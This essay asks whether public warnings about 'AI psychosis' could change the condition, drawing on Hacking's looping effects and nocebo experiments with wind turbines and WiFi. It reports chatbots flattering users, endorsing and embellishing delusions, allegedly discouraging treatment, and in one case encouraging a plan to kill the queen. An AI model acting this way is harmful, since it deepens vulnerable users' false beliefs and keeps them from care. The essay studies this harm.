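# Could public warnings about AI-induced delusion change the condition they describe?

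## The condition, its name and the ways a warning could change it

"AI psychosis" is the popular name for psychotic symptoms that appear or worsen during heavy use of a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Psychosis is a much older clinical term for a loss of contact with reality. Its symptoms include delusions, hallucinations (perceptions of things that are not there) and disordered thinking. It occurs in schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and several other conditions.

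*An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions of delusion in the two manuals psychiatrists use for diagnosis, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11. Both define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not yield to contrary evidence, and ICD-11 adds that the belief must not be normal in the person's culture. The paper cites a July 2026 YouGov poll in which roughly 10% to 20% of US adults believed that AI systems are already conscious. Under ICD-11's condition, then, someone who thinks a chatbot has feelings hardly counts as deluded for that reason alone.

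The cases reported so far mostly involve delusions, and the other symptoms of psychosis are rare. Some people become convinced that they have a spiritual mission or have uncovered a hidden truth. Others become convinced that the chatbot is sentient or divine, or that it loves them back. Hart (2025), in *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, an explainer for TIME, quotes James MacCabe of King's College London, who thinks "psychosis" may be a misnomer because the cases mostly involve delusions. "AI-associated delusions" describes them more accurately, without assuming that AI is the cause.

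### How an agreeable chatbot may strengthen a false belief

The main suspected cause is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It comes largely from training. Companies pay people to rate a model's replies, then adjust the model to make highly rated replies more likely. People tend to prefer answers that match what they already believe, and in *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that this training passes the raters' preference for agreement on to the model.

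Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, describe how a spiral might begin. A person starts using a chatbot for homework or office tasks and finds it useful. The conversation moves on to private or philosophical matters and, with nobody there to judge, the person tries out an odd idea. The chatbot endorses it and may add supporting details, some of them invented. The person becomes surer and states the idea more firmly. Because a chatbot composes each reply from the conversation so far, its next answer may endorse the idea more strongly still. A friend or relative might have raised a doubt, as *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) points out, but by this stage the person may be sleeping little and seeing few people.

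In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in the chat logs of 19 users ascribed grand significance to the user. One reply described a user's idea as the kind of thing that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The study concerns delusional conversations, so it cannot show how often such flattery is harmless.

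Dohnány and colleagues tested the feedback loop by simulating conversations about a troubling event at work between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. One copy played a user with a chosen degree of paranoia. The other played the chatbot, in one of six manners that ranged from feeding the paranoia to asking questions about it. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, paranoia on either side increased paranoia on the other. However, the prompts fixed some of the chatbot's manner in advance, and no human took part, so the simulation shows that the loop can occur in text but not whether it occurs the same way in a person's mind.

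No one yet knows how often chatbots cause the delusions. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026) conclude in *Characterizing the spiral* that no reported case has established a causal link between talking to a chatbot and developing a delusion. Causation may also run the other way, since a person who is already becoming unwell may turn to a chatbot more.

### From a question in 2023 to a name in 2025

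Concern about AI-induced delusion predates the condition's name. In August 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard published an editorial in the journal *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He was concerned because the conversation feels real and because few users understand how the machine produces it, which leaves room for suspicion. He had no patients to report at that point. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he describes the idea as a gut feeling that came from trying out the chatbots himself. Users, and especially their relatives, wrote to him afterwards.

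Press coverage began in 2025. Rolling Stone ran a story in May about families losing relatives to "AI-fueled spiritual fantasies", and in June The New York Times described users sent spiralling by ChatGPT's answers. Later that month, a Psychology Today headline used the phrase "ChatGPT psychosis". By 5 August, when Hart wrote the TIME explainer, both that phrase and "AI psychosis" were in use as shorthand. Two weeks later, Armitage (2025) used both in *AI psychosis*, on a website for British general practitioners, noting that the condition was "not (yet) a formal diagnosis". The label had reached family doctors less than four months after the Rolling Stone story, well before any systematic study of patients.

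It is still not a diagnosis. No diagnostic manual lists it, there are no agreed criteria for who has it, and psychiatrists disagree about whether to keep the name.

Officials joined in on 9 December 2025, when 42 attorneys general from US states and territories wrote to thirteen AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic (Attorneys General, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*). They listed deaths, a murder-suicide and hospitalisations for psychosis, and warned the companies that inadequate safeguards might break state law. "AI psychosis" appears in their letter only in a footnote, in the title of an article. They objected to "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and defined a delusional output as one that is false or likely to mislead, including one that makes the chatbot seem human. They therefore used "delusional" to describe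 a defective product, whereas the press label describes the state of a user.

The attorneys general made sixteen demands, including safety tests before release and recalls of products that the companies could not make safe. Two of the demands were for warnings: a notice about harmful outputs, permanently visible on the screen where people type, and a direct notification to users whom a chatbot had exposed to such outputs. The on-screen notice would be general advice, whereas a user who received the direct notification would learn that they might already have been harmed.

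### Four roles for the chatbot

John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs the Division of Digital Psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, thinks the label now covers too much. In an interview, the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*, Torous complains that people apply it whenever AI is involved at all. With the computer scientist Matthew Flathers and Spencer Roux, who brought a patient's perspective, Torous proposed in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026 to sort cases by what the chatbot contributes. They distinguish four roles:

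- *Catalyst*: the chatbot brings on symptoms in a previously healthy person. A father's question about the number pi grew into more than 300 hours of conversation and a set of delusions about formulas that could alter reality.
- *Amplifier*: the chatbot makes existing symptoms worse. An Australian woman in the early stages of psychosis deteriorated as a chatbot validated her distorted beliefs.
- *Co-author*: the chatbot helps to develop a harmful story over time, and the person may act on it. In 2021 a British teenager broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the queen, after a chatbot companion had encouraged the plan.
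- *Object*: the chatbot is what the delusion is about. A Florida man believed he had reached a sentient being inside ChatGPT. His grief at losing access to it ended in a fatal encounter with the police.

One case can fit several roles. The Florida man already had a severe mental illness, so the chatbot may have been an amplifier as well. Torous thinks true catalyst cases are very rare and hard to prove, especially from press reports, which may leave out a family history of schizophrenia.

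The typology is useful for judging what a warning can do because applying it requires a guess about what would have happened without the chatbot. Torous gives the example of someone who is developing schizophrenia and comes to believe that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Without the chatbot, the schizophrenia would probably still develop, so a warning that kept this person off chatbots would change the subject of the delusion and perhaps little else. Torous also imagines a patient whose illness is under control until a simulated romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night. A timely warning might prevent a relapse in this patient.

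### Five claims about what warnings change

"Warnings change the condition" can mean at least five things, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence at all for another.

1. Warnings change how many people fall ill. The number could drop if users who know about sycophancy learn to discount the praise. It could also rise through a nocebo effect, in which symptoms appear or worsen because a person expects them. There is a theoretical argument for modest hope. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a perfectly rational user, one who revises every belief exactly as probability theory prescribes, and finds that a sycophantic chatbot can still lead that user into a false belief. Informing the user about the sycophancy lowers the risk without eliminating it. Real support for the claim, in either direction, would be a difference in new illness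 between groups who use the same chatbots to the same extent but have seen different amounts of warning. Everyone would need the same clinical interview.

2. Warnings change what people's delusions are about. People with psychosis have worked the technology of the day into their delusions for over a century, according to *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2026). Someone who would once have received messages from the television may now receive them from a chatbot, and a vivid news story could supply the plot. The sign to look for is a growing share of delusions about AI while the total number of new psychoses stays level. Unfortunately the spread of chatbots would produce that pattern without any warnings. More telling would be patients who barely use chatbots but whose delusions repeat details from the coverage.

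3. Warnings change how people label their own experience. This is where the philosopher Ian Hacking's "looping effect" would start, in which a classification changes the people it classifies. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that people may interpret what is happening to them through a label they met online, or even in conversation with a chatbot. The claim would gain support if, among people with the same symptoms on the same questionnaire, those who had seen a warning used the name more often. Delusions make this awkward to study. As MacCabe told Hart, people who develop delusions think they are seeing reality. Someone in the middle of an episode may well reject the label, and the people who adopt it could be former patients looking back, or heavy users who are worried but not deluded. Often a relative will be the one who applies it.

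4. Warnings change how many cases doctors record. Researchers call the process by which cases come to notice ascertainment. Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to ask about chatbot use as routinely as they ask about drugs. If clinicians do so, recorded cases will go up even if not one extra person falls ill. Rereading old notes is only a partial remedy, because a doctor who never asked about chatbots will often have written nothing down. The best support would be a rise in clinics that had just begun to ask, with no matching rise in clinics that had asked every patient from the start. Clinicians can notice a real increase too, of course. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center they went to the records because they were already seeing more patients with AI-related delusions, as Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) recounts.

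5. Warnings change whether and when people seek help. A sister who has read about the pattern may recognise it early and call a doctor. But a name that sounds shameful could keep the person silent for longer. The chatbot itself may be an obstacle: among the reported cases that Augustin and colleagues review are some in which chatbots allegedly discouraged users from seeking mental health support or taking medication. What would count here is the time from first symptoms to first contact with a service, compared between households that had seen a warning and similar households that had not. It would also help to know who made the call.

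These effects can mask one another. If a warning prevents some illness but also persuades more of the people who do fall ill to see a doctor, recorded cases might rise, and the campaign would look like a failure or a cause of the problem. Conversely, a nocebo effect could make more people ill while a stigmatising name discourages them from seeing a doctor, so recorded cases could fall.

A warning can also affect people who never read it, by making companies change their products. Hart reports that OpenAI said in July 2025 that it had hired a clinical psychiatrist. In August the company admitted that its model had at times failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and it promised prompts to take breaks and better tools for detecting distress. Au Yeung and colleagues credit the wider public discussion with prompting safeguards of this kind, and the attorneys general also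 pressed for changes by threatening legal action. If cases later fall, warnings may be partly responsible even if no user behaved differently because of one. Researchers could in principle separate the effect of product changes from the direct effect of warnings on users, because a product change has a date and reaches only one company's customers, while news coverage reaches the users of every chatbot. A fall confined to the altered product would point to the company's changes. If several companies change their chatbots in the same few months, that comparison becomes much less informative.

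## How a classification can change the people it describes

A new name for an illness changes people slowly, if at all, whereas a company can change its chatbot on a known date. The best-known account of how a name might change people is the looping effect, which the Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking set out in his 1995 paper "The Looping Effects of Human Kinds". It starts from the fact that people, unlike substances such as sulphur, can find out what experts call them. The process has four steps.

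1. Experts make a category. They give it a name and a theory of what the people in it are like.
2. People learn of it, perhaps from a doctor who applies it to them, perhaps from a newspaper or a friend.
3. Some of them reinterpret their feelings and their past in its terms, and begin to act differently.
4. Experts notice that the people no longer fit the description, and revise it.

People then respond to the revised category. Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, quotes the 1995 paper's description of this step: "the classified change again, loop upon loop".

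Hacking did not predict whether people would change to fit a description or to escape it. Khalidi (2010), in *Interactive Kinds*, distinguishes self-fulfilling categories, where people grow into the description, from self-defeating ones, where people change to escape it. "Child abuser" can be self-defeating, because some people classified this way reject the label and change their behaviour until it no longer fits. People who warn the public about chatbots likewise hope that heavy users will see themselves in the description, stop talking to the chatbot through the night, and never develop the condition.

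Hacking later revised the theory in *The Social Construction of What?* (1999), which contrasted "interactive kinds", which affect the people they classify, with "indifferent kinds" such as quarks, which stay the same whatever physicists call them. The book also explained that a classification can affect people who have never heard the word. For example, schools once put children described as hyperactive in rooms with bare walls and curtained windows, under a teacher in a plain black dress, so that nothing would excite them.

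By 2007 Hacking no longer believed that interactive kinds formed a distinct class. *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2007) instead describes five elements that act on one another: the classification, the people, institutions, knowledge and experts. "Knowledge" here means whatever passes for knowledge at the time, including claims that later prove badly wrong. For AI psychosis, the classification is the label itself and the people are chatbot users. The institutions include newspapers, clinics and AI companies. The knowledge is the belief that a flattering chatbot can bring on delusions, and the experts are the psychiatrists and AI researchers whom reporters interview.

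### Multiple personality disorder

Hacking's main case is multiple personality disorder, in which one person seems to have several distinct personalities, or "alters". Around 1970 a few sensational cases appeared, similar to what doctors had discussed a century earlier and largely forgotten. A few psychiatrists began to diagnose the disorder, and more and more unhappy people began to show the symptoms. The early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the mean was seventeen.

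Therapists treating multiple personality drew out more alters as part of the treatment, so each therapist came to expect a larger number. They also looked for a cause, and settled on repressed sexual abuse in early childhood. Patients who knew the theory then retrieved memories of abuse, which seemed to confirm it. Oprah Winfrey and Geraldo Rivera covered the subject on afternoon television, and for a time, Hacking recalls, "everyone" believed in the link with abuse. In 1983 Hacking had said confidently that there could never be "split bars", where people with multiple personalities would gather as gay people gather in gay bars, but in 1991 he went to one.

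The loop also did harm outside the clinic. The London Review of Books' *Laying Out the Moods*, a review of Hacking's book on the disorder, describes patients suing their families and families suing therapists. *The politics of remembering*, Collins's review of the same book, describes a growing conflict between groups that wanted to expose widespread child sexual abuse and an opposing camp around the False Memory Syndrome Foundation. Child abuse was real and common, which is partly why the retrieved memories were so hard to judge.

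Psychiatrists eventually renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder. Patients no longer arrived with several separate personalities once psychiatrists stopped expecting them to.

This history's evidence that a name can make people ill is weaker than it looks. It has no comparison group. The therapists were asking for alters, so the rise from three to seventeen may have come more from hours of therapy than from the name or the television programmes. The patients were also unhappy before anyone diagnosed them. *Laying Out the Moods* asks whether committed therapists were creating the disorder in suggestible patients, or whether it was a new symptom of an old disease. If it was a new symptom, the form of the patients' illness changed, but the number of ill people need not have risen.

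Hacking tried to get round this dispute by separating two claims. The first is that there were no multiple personalities in 1955 and many in 1985. Believers reject this because they think undiagnosed cases existed in 1955, and sceptics reject it because they think there were no real cases in 1985 either. The second claim is that being a multiple was not a way to be a person in 1955, when nobody experienced themselves as one or dealt with their family and employer as one, but that by 1985 it was. Hacking thought both camps could accept the second claim, and that looping works through such ways of being a person.

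Autism shows why the distinction is useful. Autistic children existed before 1943, when the psychiatrist Leo Kanner named infantile autism. But nobody could live as a "high-functioning autistic person" until some diagnosed children had grown up, acquired language and social skills, and so changed what experts thought autism was. Other adults, never diagnosed, then recognised themselves in the new description. Over the same decades, the recorded rate rose about tenfold from an early London figure of 4.5 per 10,000. Hacking's reasons include wider diagnostic criteria and greater awareness in schools and health services, both of which can raise the recorded rate without any increase in the number of autistic children.

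In this respect, AI-associated delusions resemble autism more than multiple personality. The people in the first press stories of May and June 2025 had fallen ill before "ChatGPT psychosis" appeared in a headline, and the Windsor Castle intruder acted in 2021. The name cannot have caused those cases, though it could still affect later ones. In the summer of 2025, it became possible for people to see themselves or a relative as a person with AI psychosis.

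### What the critics dispute

Tsou argues that Hacking conflated classificatory feedback with looping. Almost any diagnosis produces classificatory feedback, meaning that it changes the person who receives it. A loop also requires many people in the category to change in the same way, and by enough that experts have to revise the category. An HIV diagnosis changes how a patient lives and feels, but no amount of stress or stigma will make doctors redefine the virus. Tsou thinks feedback will usually not change a category that tracks a stable biological condition, and gives schizophrenia as one example. Its symptoms vary less across cultures than those of milder depression and anxiety, which suggests that biology determines more of them.

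Tsou accepts that looping has a limited effect even on depression. Sadness, joylessness and lack of energy occur everywhere, but patients in China more often complain of headaches and dizziness, and patients in the West of guilt. Looping may help to create such local variants without changing the shared symptoms.

Tsou disputes the general claim that every category of people is a moving target. It is debatable whether Hacking held that view, and he also insisted that no two cases of looping would be alike. But the two do disagree about schizophrenia. In 1999 Hacking conjectured that patients felt free to mention hallucinations because Eugen Bleuler, the Swiss psychiatrist who introduced the name, was not troubled by them, and that so many patients mentioned them that the psychiatrist Kurt Schneider put hearing voices at the top of a list of key symptoms just before the Second World War. Later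 the diagnosis went out of fashion, and hallucinations lost their central place in the manuals.

Even if this is right, it concerns what patients told their doctors and what the doctors then counted, and gives no reason to think that the name changed how many people heard voices. A similar loop for AI-associated delusions might change what patients mention and what goes into the criteria without changing how many people are ill. Tsou's argument applies best when the chatbot amplifies an illness that was already developing, and less well to any true catalyst cases, because nobody knows whether those share the same biological basis.

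Laimann (2020), in *Capricious Kinds*, complains that the debate about looping centres on instability, when feedback can equally keep a category stable. If patients learn the published description and come to match it, experts will find their description confirmed and see no reason to revise it. So if reports of AI psychosis keep showing the same few themes, that could mean the pattern is real, that people have learned it, or some of both.

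The philosopher Rachel Cooper attacked a different part of the theory in "Why Hacking Is Wrong about Human Kinds" (2004), Hacking's use of looping to distinguish the human sciences from the natural ones. One of her counterexamples is marijuana. After governments classified the plant as an illegal drug, growers hid it and bred much stronger strains. Bacteria, too, change in response to antibiotics. Hacking's answer was that microbes do not change through awareness of what people are doing to them. Cooper replied that someone would need to give a reason why being affected by ideas matters more than being affected by antibiotics. In 2007 Hacking withdrew from the argument, saying that neither the human nor the natural class was clear enough to say whether the two were distinct.

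For a public warning, whether looping requires people to be aware of how they are classified matters much more than whether marijuana loops. Khalidi argues that it does not require this awareness, and that people other than those classified can drive the loop. Hacking had conceded nearly as much when discussing autistic children, by counting among the effects of a classification its consequences for people close to those it describes. A name can therefore affect a person either because that person adopts it or because other people adopt it and treat the person differently.

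The philosopher Şerife Tekin objects that Hacking's theory lacks a mechanism. According to Gauld, Nicolle and colleagues (2025) in *The role of clinicians in the looping effect*, her criticism is that Hacking never specified what he took a self or a mental disorder to be, so it is unclear what a label acts on when it changes somebody. Tekin proposes that it acts on people's concepts of themselves and the stories they tell about their lives.

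Russell (2024), in *Psychiatry as Mind-shaping*, proposes a more social mechanism. People need to make sense to one another, so they tend to behave as others expect someone of their kind to behave. A person whom a class treats as the teacher acts more like one, and a diagnosis brings similar expectations. Russell draws on a study by Örmon and colleagues of women who had suffered abuse and were seeking psychiatric care. Staff listened to a patient with a bipolar diagnosis because they regarded bipolar disorder as serious. Some women therefore wore hospital clothes, left off make-up and cried to look like people who deserved help. Russell argues that they were presenting real distress in a form staff would recognise, not pretending to be ill. This is good evidence that people fit their behaviour to a category when care depends on it, but not that their symptoms changed.

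Symptoms might also change through what Hacking called "biolooping", in which ideas about illness can alter the body directly, as when people who think they are ill become ill. The nocebo effect is an example, and unlike ordinary looping, it is well suited to experiments.

### How clinicians start and break loops

Clinicians introduce the category to patients, and revisions to the category depend largely on what clinicians report about patients. Gauld and colleagues point out that the form in which patients encounter the category depends on the clinician. A psychoanalyst will explore the patient's history, while a cognitive behavioural therapist will ask how the patient responds to particular situations, and the two may reach different diagnoses.

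The patient's response then changes the clinician, often within weeks or months. An inexperienced clinician may miss autism in a woman who has learned to behave as people expect women to. Once she has the diagnosis, she may be able to explain her difficulties better, and the clinician will recognise the next such patient sooner. Official manuals change far more slowly. Nineteen years passed between the fourth and fifth editions of the American DSM.

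AI psychosis is not in any diagnostic manual, so only this quick clinical loop can be running so far. A psychiatrist reads about chatbots, asks the next patient about them, hears that the patient uses one every night, and thinks of psychosis slightly differently the following week. Au Yeung and colleagues want clinicians to take a structured "technological history", with questions about night-time use, whether the patient has given the AI a name, and how the patient copes without it. These questions would make records easier to compare, and would also show patients which parts of their story interest the doctor.

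Gauld and colleagues worry more about loops that fail. In what they call a "looping break", a clinician discounts what a patient says because of prejudice against people like that patient, so the patient's experience never reaches the people who revise the category. This is more likely with psychosis, because a doctor may dismiss real chest pain as another delusion. They consider such breaks harmful because patients' responses to a diagnosis could help improve it.

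Yet Hacking describes an Ontario doctor who deliberately broke a loop. When a patient announced that she had multiple personalities, the doctor demanded to see her health insurance card, which had one photograph and one name on it, and said this was the person under treatment. Hacking thought a patient convinced by this doctor would very probably become a different kind of person from one whose doctor believed in multiple personalities. A clinician treating an AI-associated delusion has to combine doubt with belief, declining to agree that the chatbot has chosen the patient but believing the patient's account of talking to it until dawn.

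### A label that the chatbot can repeat

Au Yeung and colleagues bring up looping at the end of their arguments for and against recognising AI psychosis as a diagnosis. They treat it as something clinicians and researchers should know about, not as a reason to refuse recognition. They write that looping effects "could plausibly be amplified" because the media cover the condition so heavily. They also suggest that people may pick up the label online or from a chatbot, but they offer no data for this and describe no case in which it happened.

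The category is shifting anyway, and patients may have little to do with it. The same paper warns that "AI psychosis" could become slang for a model's errors or for ordinary heavy use. It also describes a real risk that people already apply the term to mania without psychosis and to intense emotional dependence on a chatbot. If the category widens in this way, it will include more people even if nobody's mental state changes.

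A chatbot would spread a label in an unusual way. Unlike a talk show, which gives every viewer the same message, a chatbot that has picked up the phrase from its training text or a web search can apply it to one user's own account, answer follow-up questions, and return to it the next night. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. A worried user who asks "is this AI psychosis?" may get a yes, and a deluded user who declares that AI psychosis is what frightened people call an awakening may get one too. The same product could push the label on people who do not need it and help talk other people out of it when they do. The closest precedent is perhaps the therapist who drew out a patient's alternate personalities and also taught the patient what alternate personalities were.

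The effect could also be good. A chatbot might use the name to explain why the user should stop and ring somebody. The direct notification that the attorneys general demanded in December 2025 would be similar, with the company choosing the words. All of this is conjecture, but chat logs could test some of it, since they would record when the phrase first appeared, whether the user or the chatbot introduced it, and what the user wrote before and afterwards.

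### Whether a deluded person can loop

The third step of the loop requires a person to recognise themselves in a description. Someone who lacks insight, the ability to see that they are ill, would seem unable to do this. Millard (2016), in *Concepts, Diagnosis and the History of Medicine*, discusses a comparable difficulty with Munchausen syndrome, in which people fabricate symptoms to be patients. Most of them never accept the diagnosis, because they are trying to live as patients with a different one. Millard grants that this too is a reaction to a label and may well count as looping. The comparison with delusion is limited, since people with Munchausen syndrome deliberately deceive their doctors, while deluded people are sincere.

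Hacking thought that people with schizophrenia were "intensely aware" of how others classify and treat them, despite periodic lapses in their logic and sense of reality. He thought medication had made more of them aware. Because their insight comes and goes, the effect of a label depends heavily on when they encounter it.

Before an episode, a user who is sleeping badly and half convinced of some discovery can still read a public warning and recognize themselves in it. That may be enough to make them stop using the chatbot. The same warning may also give an anxious person, who was never going to become deluded, a list of symptoms to watch for.

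During the episode, the label probably affects the person mostly through other people. A brother might take the phone away, or a nurse might interpret an odd remark about software as a symptom. The label then changes the person's circumstances, much as it changed the hyperactive children's classroom, even if the person never applies it to themselves. The label could also become part of the delusion. Someone who believes they have uncovered a hidden truth might take talk of "AI psychosis" as proof that powerful people want that truth suppressed.

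After recovery, people can again respond to the label directly, and this may be when looping has the most room. Former patients can use the label to explain a frightening period of their lives, in which an ordinary question led to flattery and the flattery led to a mission. This may relieve some shame. They can also change the category by describing the condition from experience, as autistic adults did. But once they know the published pattern, their memories may drift towards it. Later case histories would then agree with earlier ones partly because the patients had read about the earlier ones. Chat logs from the time are better evidence on this point than anyone's recollection, and histories taken before the summer of 2025 are better than those taken since.

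### How far publicity could multiply cases

The theory does not establish how many extra cases publicity might produce. A simple model, using figures chosen only for illustration, can show what would have to be true for the number to be large.

Suppose that N people become ill for reasons that have nothing to do with publicity. Suppose also that publicity about each case leads, on average, to g further cases that would not otherwise have happened, and that those cases receive the same publicity as the rest. With N = 100 and g = 0.2, the 100 initial cases lead to 20 more, the 20 lead to 4, the 4 to 0.8, and so on. The total T consists of the initial cases plus g for every case in the total, so T = N + gT, which gives

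T = N / (1 − g).

At g = 0.2 the total is 125, at g = 0.5 it is 200, and at g = 0.9 it would reach 1,000. The total grows without limit only when g is 1 or more, because each round of cases then matches or exceeds the one before. Below that, the process dies out. A loop can therefore be real and add only a modest number of cases. If warnings on balance prevent illness, g is negative, and at −0.2 the 100 cases would fall to about 83.

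The average, g, covers all cases, and most never reach a newspaper. If one case in fifty does, and each story leads to ten further cases, g is only 0.2, even though any single story would look alarming. In practice, g would also fall over time as readers get used to the stories, editors lose interest, and fewer people remain at risk.

The model also measures only the number of cases, whereas looping in Hacking's sense concerns the description. With g at zero, the same number of people could fall ill each year while their symptoms, and then the experts' criteria, changed. With g at 0.5, every new case might look the same as the old ones. This would not be a loop by Tsou's standard, though it would be a much worse outcome for the people concerned.

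Nobody has measured g for AI-associated delusions, and we don't know whether it is positive or negative. A value of 0.2 would add 25 cases for every 100, an increase that would be easy to miss in a year when the number of chatbot users grew by a quarter.

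## Experiments on expectation: can a warning produce the symptom it names?

For g to be positive, news stories must be able to make readers ill. The best-studied way they might do this is the nocebo effect. Psychologists can test for it in an afternoon by warning one group about something harmless, exposing everybody to it and counting the symptoms. Several teams have done this with wind turbines and WiFi, using real television footage as the warning. But they counted symptoms such as headaches and dizziness, which are very different from the conviction that a chatbot is divine.

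### How an expectation becomes a symptom

Most people have minor symptoms most of the time. Crichton and Petrie (2015), in *Health complaints and wind turbines*, cite a population survey in which the median respondent had five symptoms over a week and only about one in ten had none. Someone who has just read that turbines cause dizziness is therefore likely to have symptoms they could attribute to turbines. *The Link between Health Complaints and Wind Turbines* describes a "cognitive body search", in which the person checks for the sensations they have read about, notices some they would normally ignore, and interprets ambiguous ones as effects of the turbines. Patients who start a new drug, or who see news coverage of its side effects, may do the same.

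Anxiety makes this worse, and can also act on the body directly. Verrender, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *What is the effect of alarmist media and radiofrequency electromagnetic field (RF‐EMF)*, describe pain experiments by Benedetti and colleagues in which people received an inert substance with a suggestion that their pain would increase. Their anxious anticipation activated two separate biochemical pathways. One involves cholecystokinin, a chemical messenger that affects pain, and the other releases the stress hormone cortisol.

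People pick up negative expectations from what others tell them, which researchers call verbal suggestion. They also learn them by watching someone else react, and through conditioning, in which a harmless cue becomes linked to an unpleasant result through repeated pairing. For example, after chemotherapy has made a patient sick several times, the patient may feel sick on arriving for the next session. According to *How to prevent, minimize, or extinguish nocebo effects in pain*, all three kinds of learning can change involuntary bodily responses as well as behaviour.

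A newspaper can offer only words and examples, but words alone can have a large effect, at least on pain. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* gives pooled results from a review of 37 experiments on pain and itch in healthy people. For pain, the effect of verbal suggestion alone was 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.86), compared with 0.71 for suggestion combined with conditioning. Those figures come from different sets of studies, but *The Nocebo Effect* describes a direct comparison by Colloca and colleagues. They found that when electric shocks were painful, a verbal warning alone increased the pain about as much as a warning combined with conditioning. Placebo effects, by contrast, depend more on experience.

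*Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* also covers a spinal imaging study in which an inert cream with a bad reputation increased both the pain from a fixed amount of heat and the pain-related activity in the spinal cord. This suggests that the extra pain is not merely something people report to please the experimenter.

Stories about AI psychosis often include both an expert who explains the danger and a family that describes what happened, so readers get a suggestion and an example. *The "Are You OK?" Paradox*, a review of negative suggestion in healthcare, describes how repeated negative messages can train people to expect symptoms and watch for them. Stories about AI psychosis are also repeated, so if they have a nocebo effect, it may be larger than the effect of a single story.

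### Alarming films about turbines and WiFi

Wind turbines produce some infrasound (sound too low-pitched to hear), as do traffic, ocean waves and the human heart. *Should limit values be set for infrasound caused by wind turbines?* concludes that infrasound from turbines poses no direct threat to health. Many people still blame it for headaches, nausea and poor sleep.

In *Can Expectations Produce Symptoms From Infrasound Associated With Wind Turbines?*, Crichton, Dodd and colleagues randomly assigned 54 students to watch one of two films, each just under six minutes long. One contained television footage of people describing illnesses they attributed to a local wind farm. In the other, experts explained that infrasound from wind farms would not cause symptoms. Every student then sat through ten minutes of infrasound and ten minutes of silence, believing both were infrasound. The experimenter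 did not know which was which.

The students who had seen the alarming film reported 6.6 symptoms before the infrasound and 8.9 during it, compared with 6.4 before the silence and 8.2 during it. The reassured students reported about six symptoms throughout both sessions. Real infrasound therefore made no difference, but the film did. Its effect size was r = 0.37, so it explained about 14% of the variation in how much people's symptoms changed.

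The alarmed students also reported more of the symptoms that believers in "wind turbine syndrome" consider typical, such as ear pressure and dizziness, than of less typical ones such as aching legs. This pattern would be expected if people develop the particular symptoms they hear about, but the alarming film cannot fully explain it, because the reassured students showed the same tendency during the infrasound.

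This is still the clearest demonstration that ordinary media content can produce the complaint it describes. The effect was about two extra symptoms, mostly mild, in a ten-minute session. Crichton and colleagues acknowledge that a questionnaire cannot show whether the students felt more symptoms or only reported more.

*Are media warnings about the adverse health effects of modern life self-fulfilling?* (Witthöft and Rubin, 2013) describes a similar experiment on WiFi with 147 people. Of these, 76 watched a television report about its dangers and 71 watched a control film. Each person then wore a headband with a fake antenna and watched a WiFi symbol flash on a laptop for fifteen minutes. There was no WiFi signal, yet 82 people reported symptoms they blamed on it. Two found the effects so unpleasant that they asked to stop early, according to Discover's *How to Convince People WiFi Is Making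 Them Sick*.

Witthöft told the magazine that he had expected the frightening film to increase symptoms generally, but it did so mainly among people who were already anxious (β = 0.22, a small effect). Among those who blamed the fake signal for their symptoms, people who had seen the frightening film were also more likely to conclude that they were sensitive to electromagnetic fields. This second effect may be more relevant to AI psychosis, because a person notices a real sensation, finds an explanation on television and ends up with a new belief about themselves. But the effect was small and only just statistically significant (β = 0.16, p = 0.049).

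Later experiments have given less support to the idea that alarming films cause symptoms. In 2017 a group led by Bräscher showed 65 people either a negative or a neutral report and then asked them to rate stimuli applied to their hands. According to ARPANSA, Australia's radiation protection agency, those who had seen the negative report tended to think themselves more sensitive to electromagnetic fields. Bräscher and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective study of nocebo effects related to symptoms of idiopathic environmental intolerance*, tested people twice, a week apart. Fake WiFi made touches feel stronger and more unpleasant in both sessions, and increased the electrical activity of the skin, a sign of bodily arousal. But it made no difference whether people had watched a film about health risks or one about the mobile phone trade.

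This null result is sometimes overlooked. Sandra and Inzlicht's *Why Mental Health Awareness Can Harm* lists the 2020 experiment among studies in which awareness videos worsened people's symptoms. The experiment did find a nocebo effect, but the video didn't cause it.

Verrender and colleagues also failed to replicate their earlier finding, from an experiment with 44 people, that an alarmist film increased symptoms. They repeated the test with 144 people, half of whom watched fifteen minutes of the documentary "Generation Zapped". The film made viewers much more worried about phones and WiFi (r = 0.64) but had no detectable effect on their symptoms.

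Learning that the transmitter was on did have an effect. The researchers told each participant whether they would be exposed, and demonstrated it with a meter that beeped and flashed. On a 3,400-point scale (34 symptoms, each scored out of 100), symptom scores rose by 138 points among people who knew they were exposed and fell by 48 among people who knew they were not. This difference accounted for about 24% of the variation (ω² = 0.24). The exposed group received a real signal, but in blinded experiments real and fake signals generally produce the same symptoms.

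I think the best explanation for the weak films is that the comparison groups had received a warning too.

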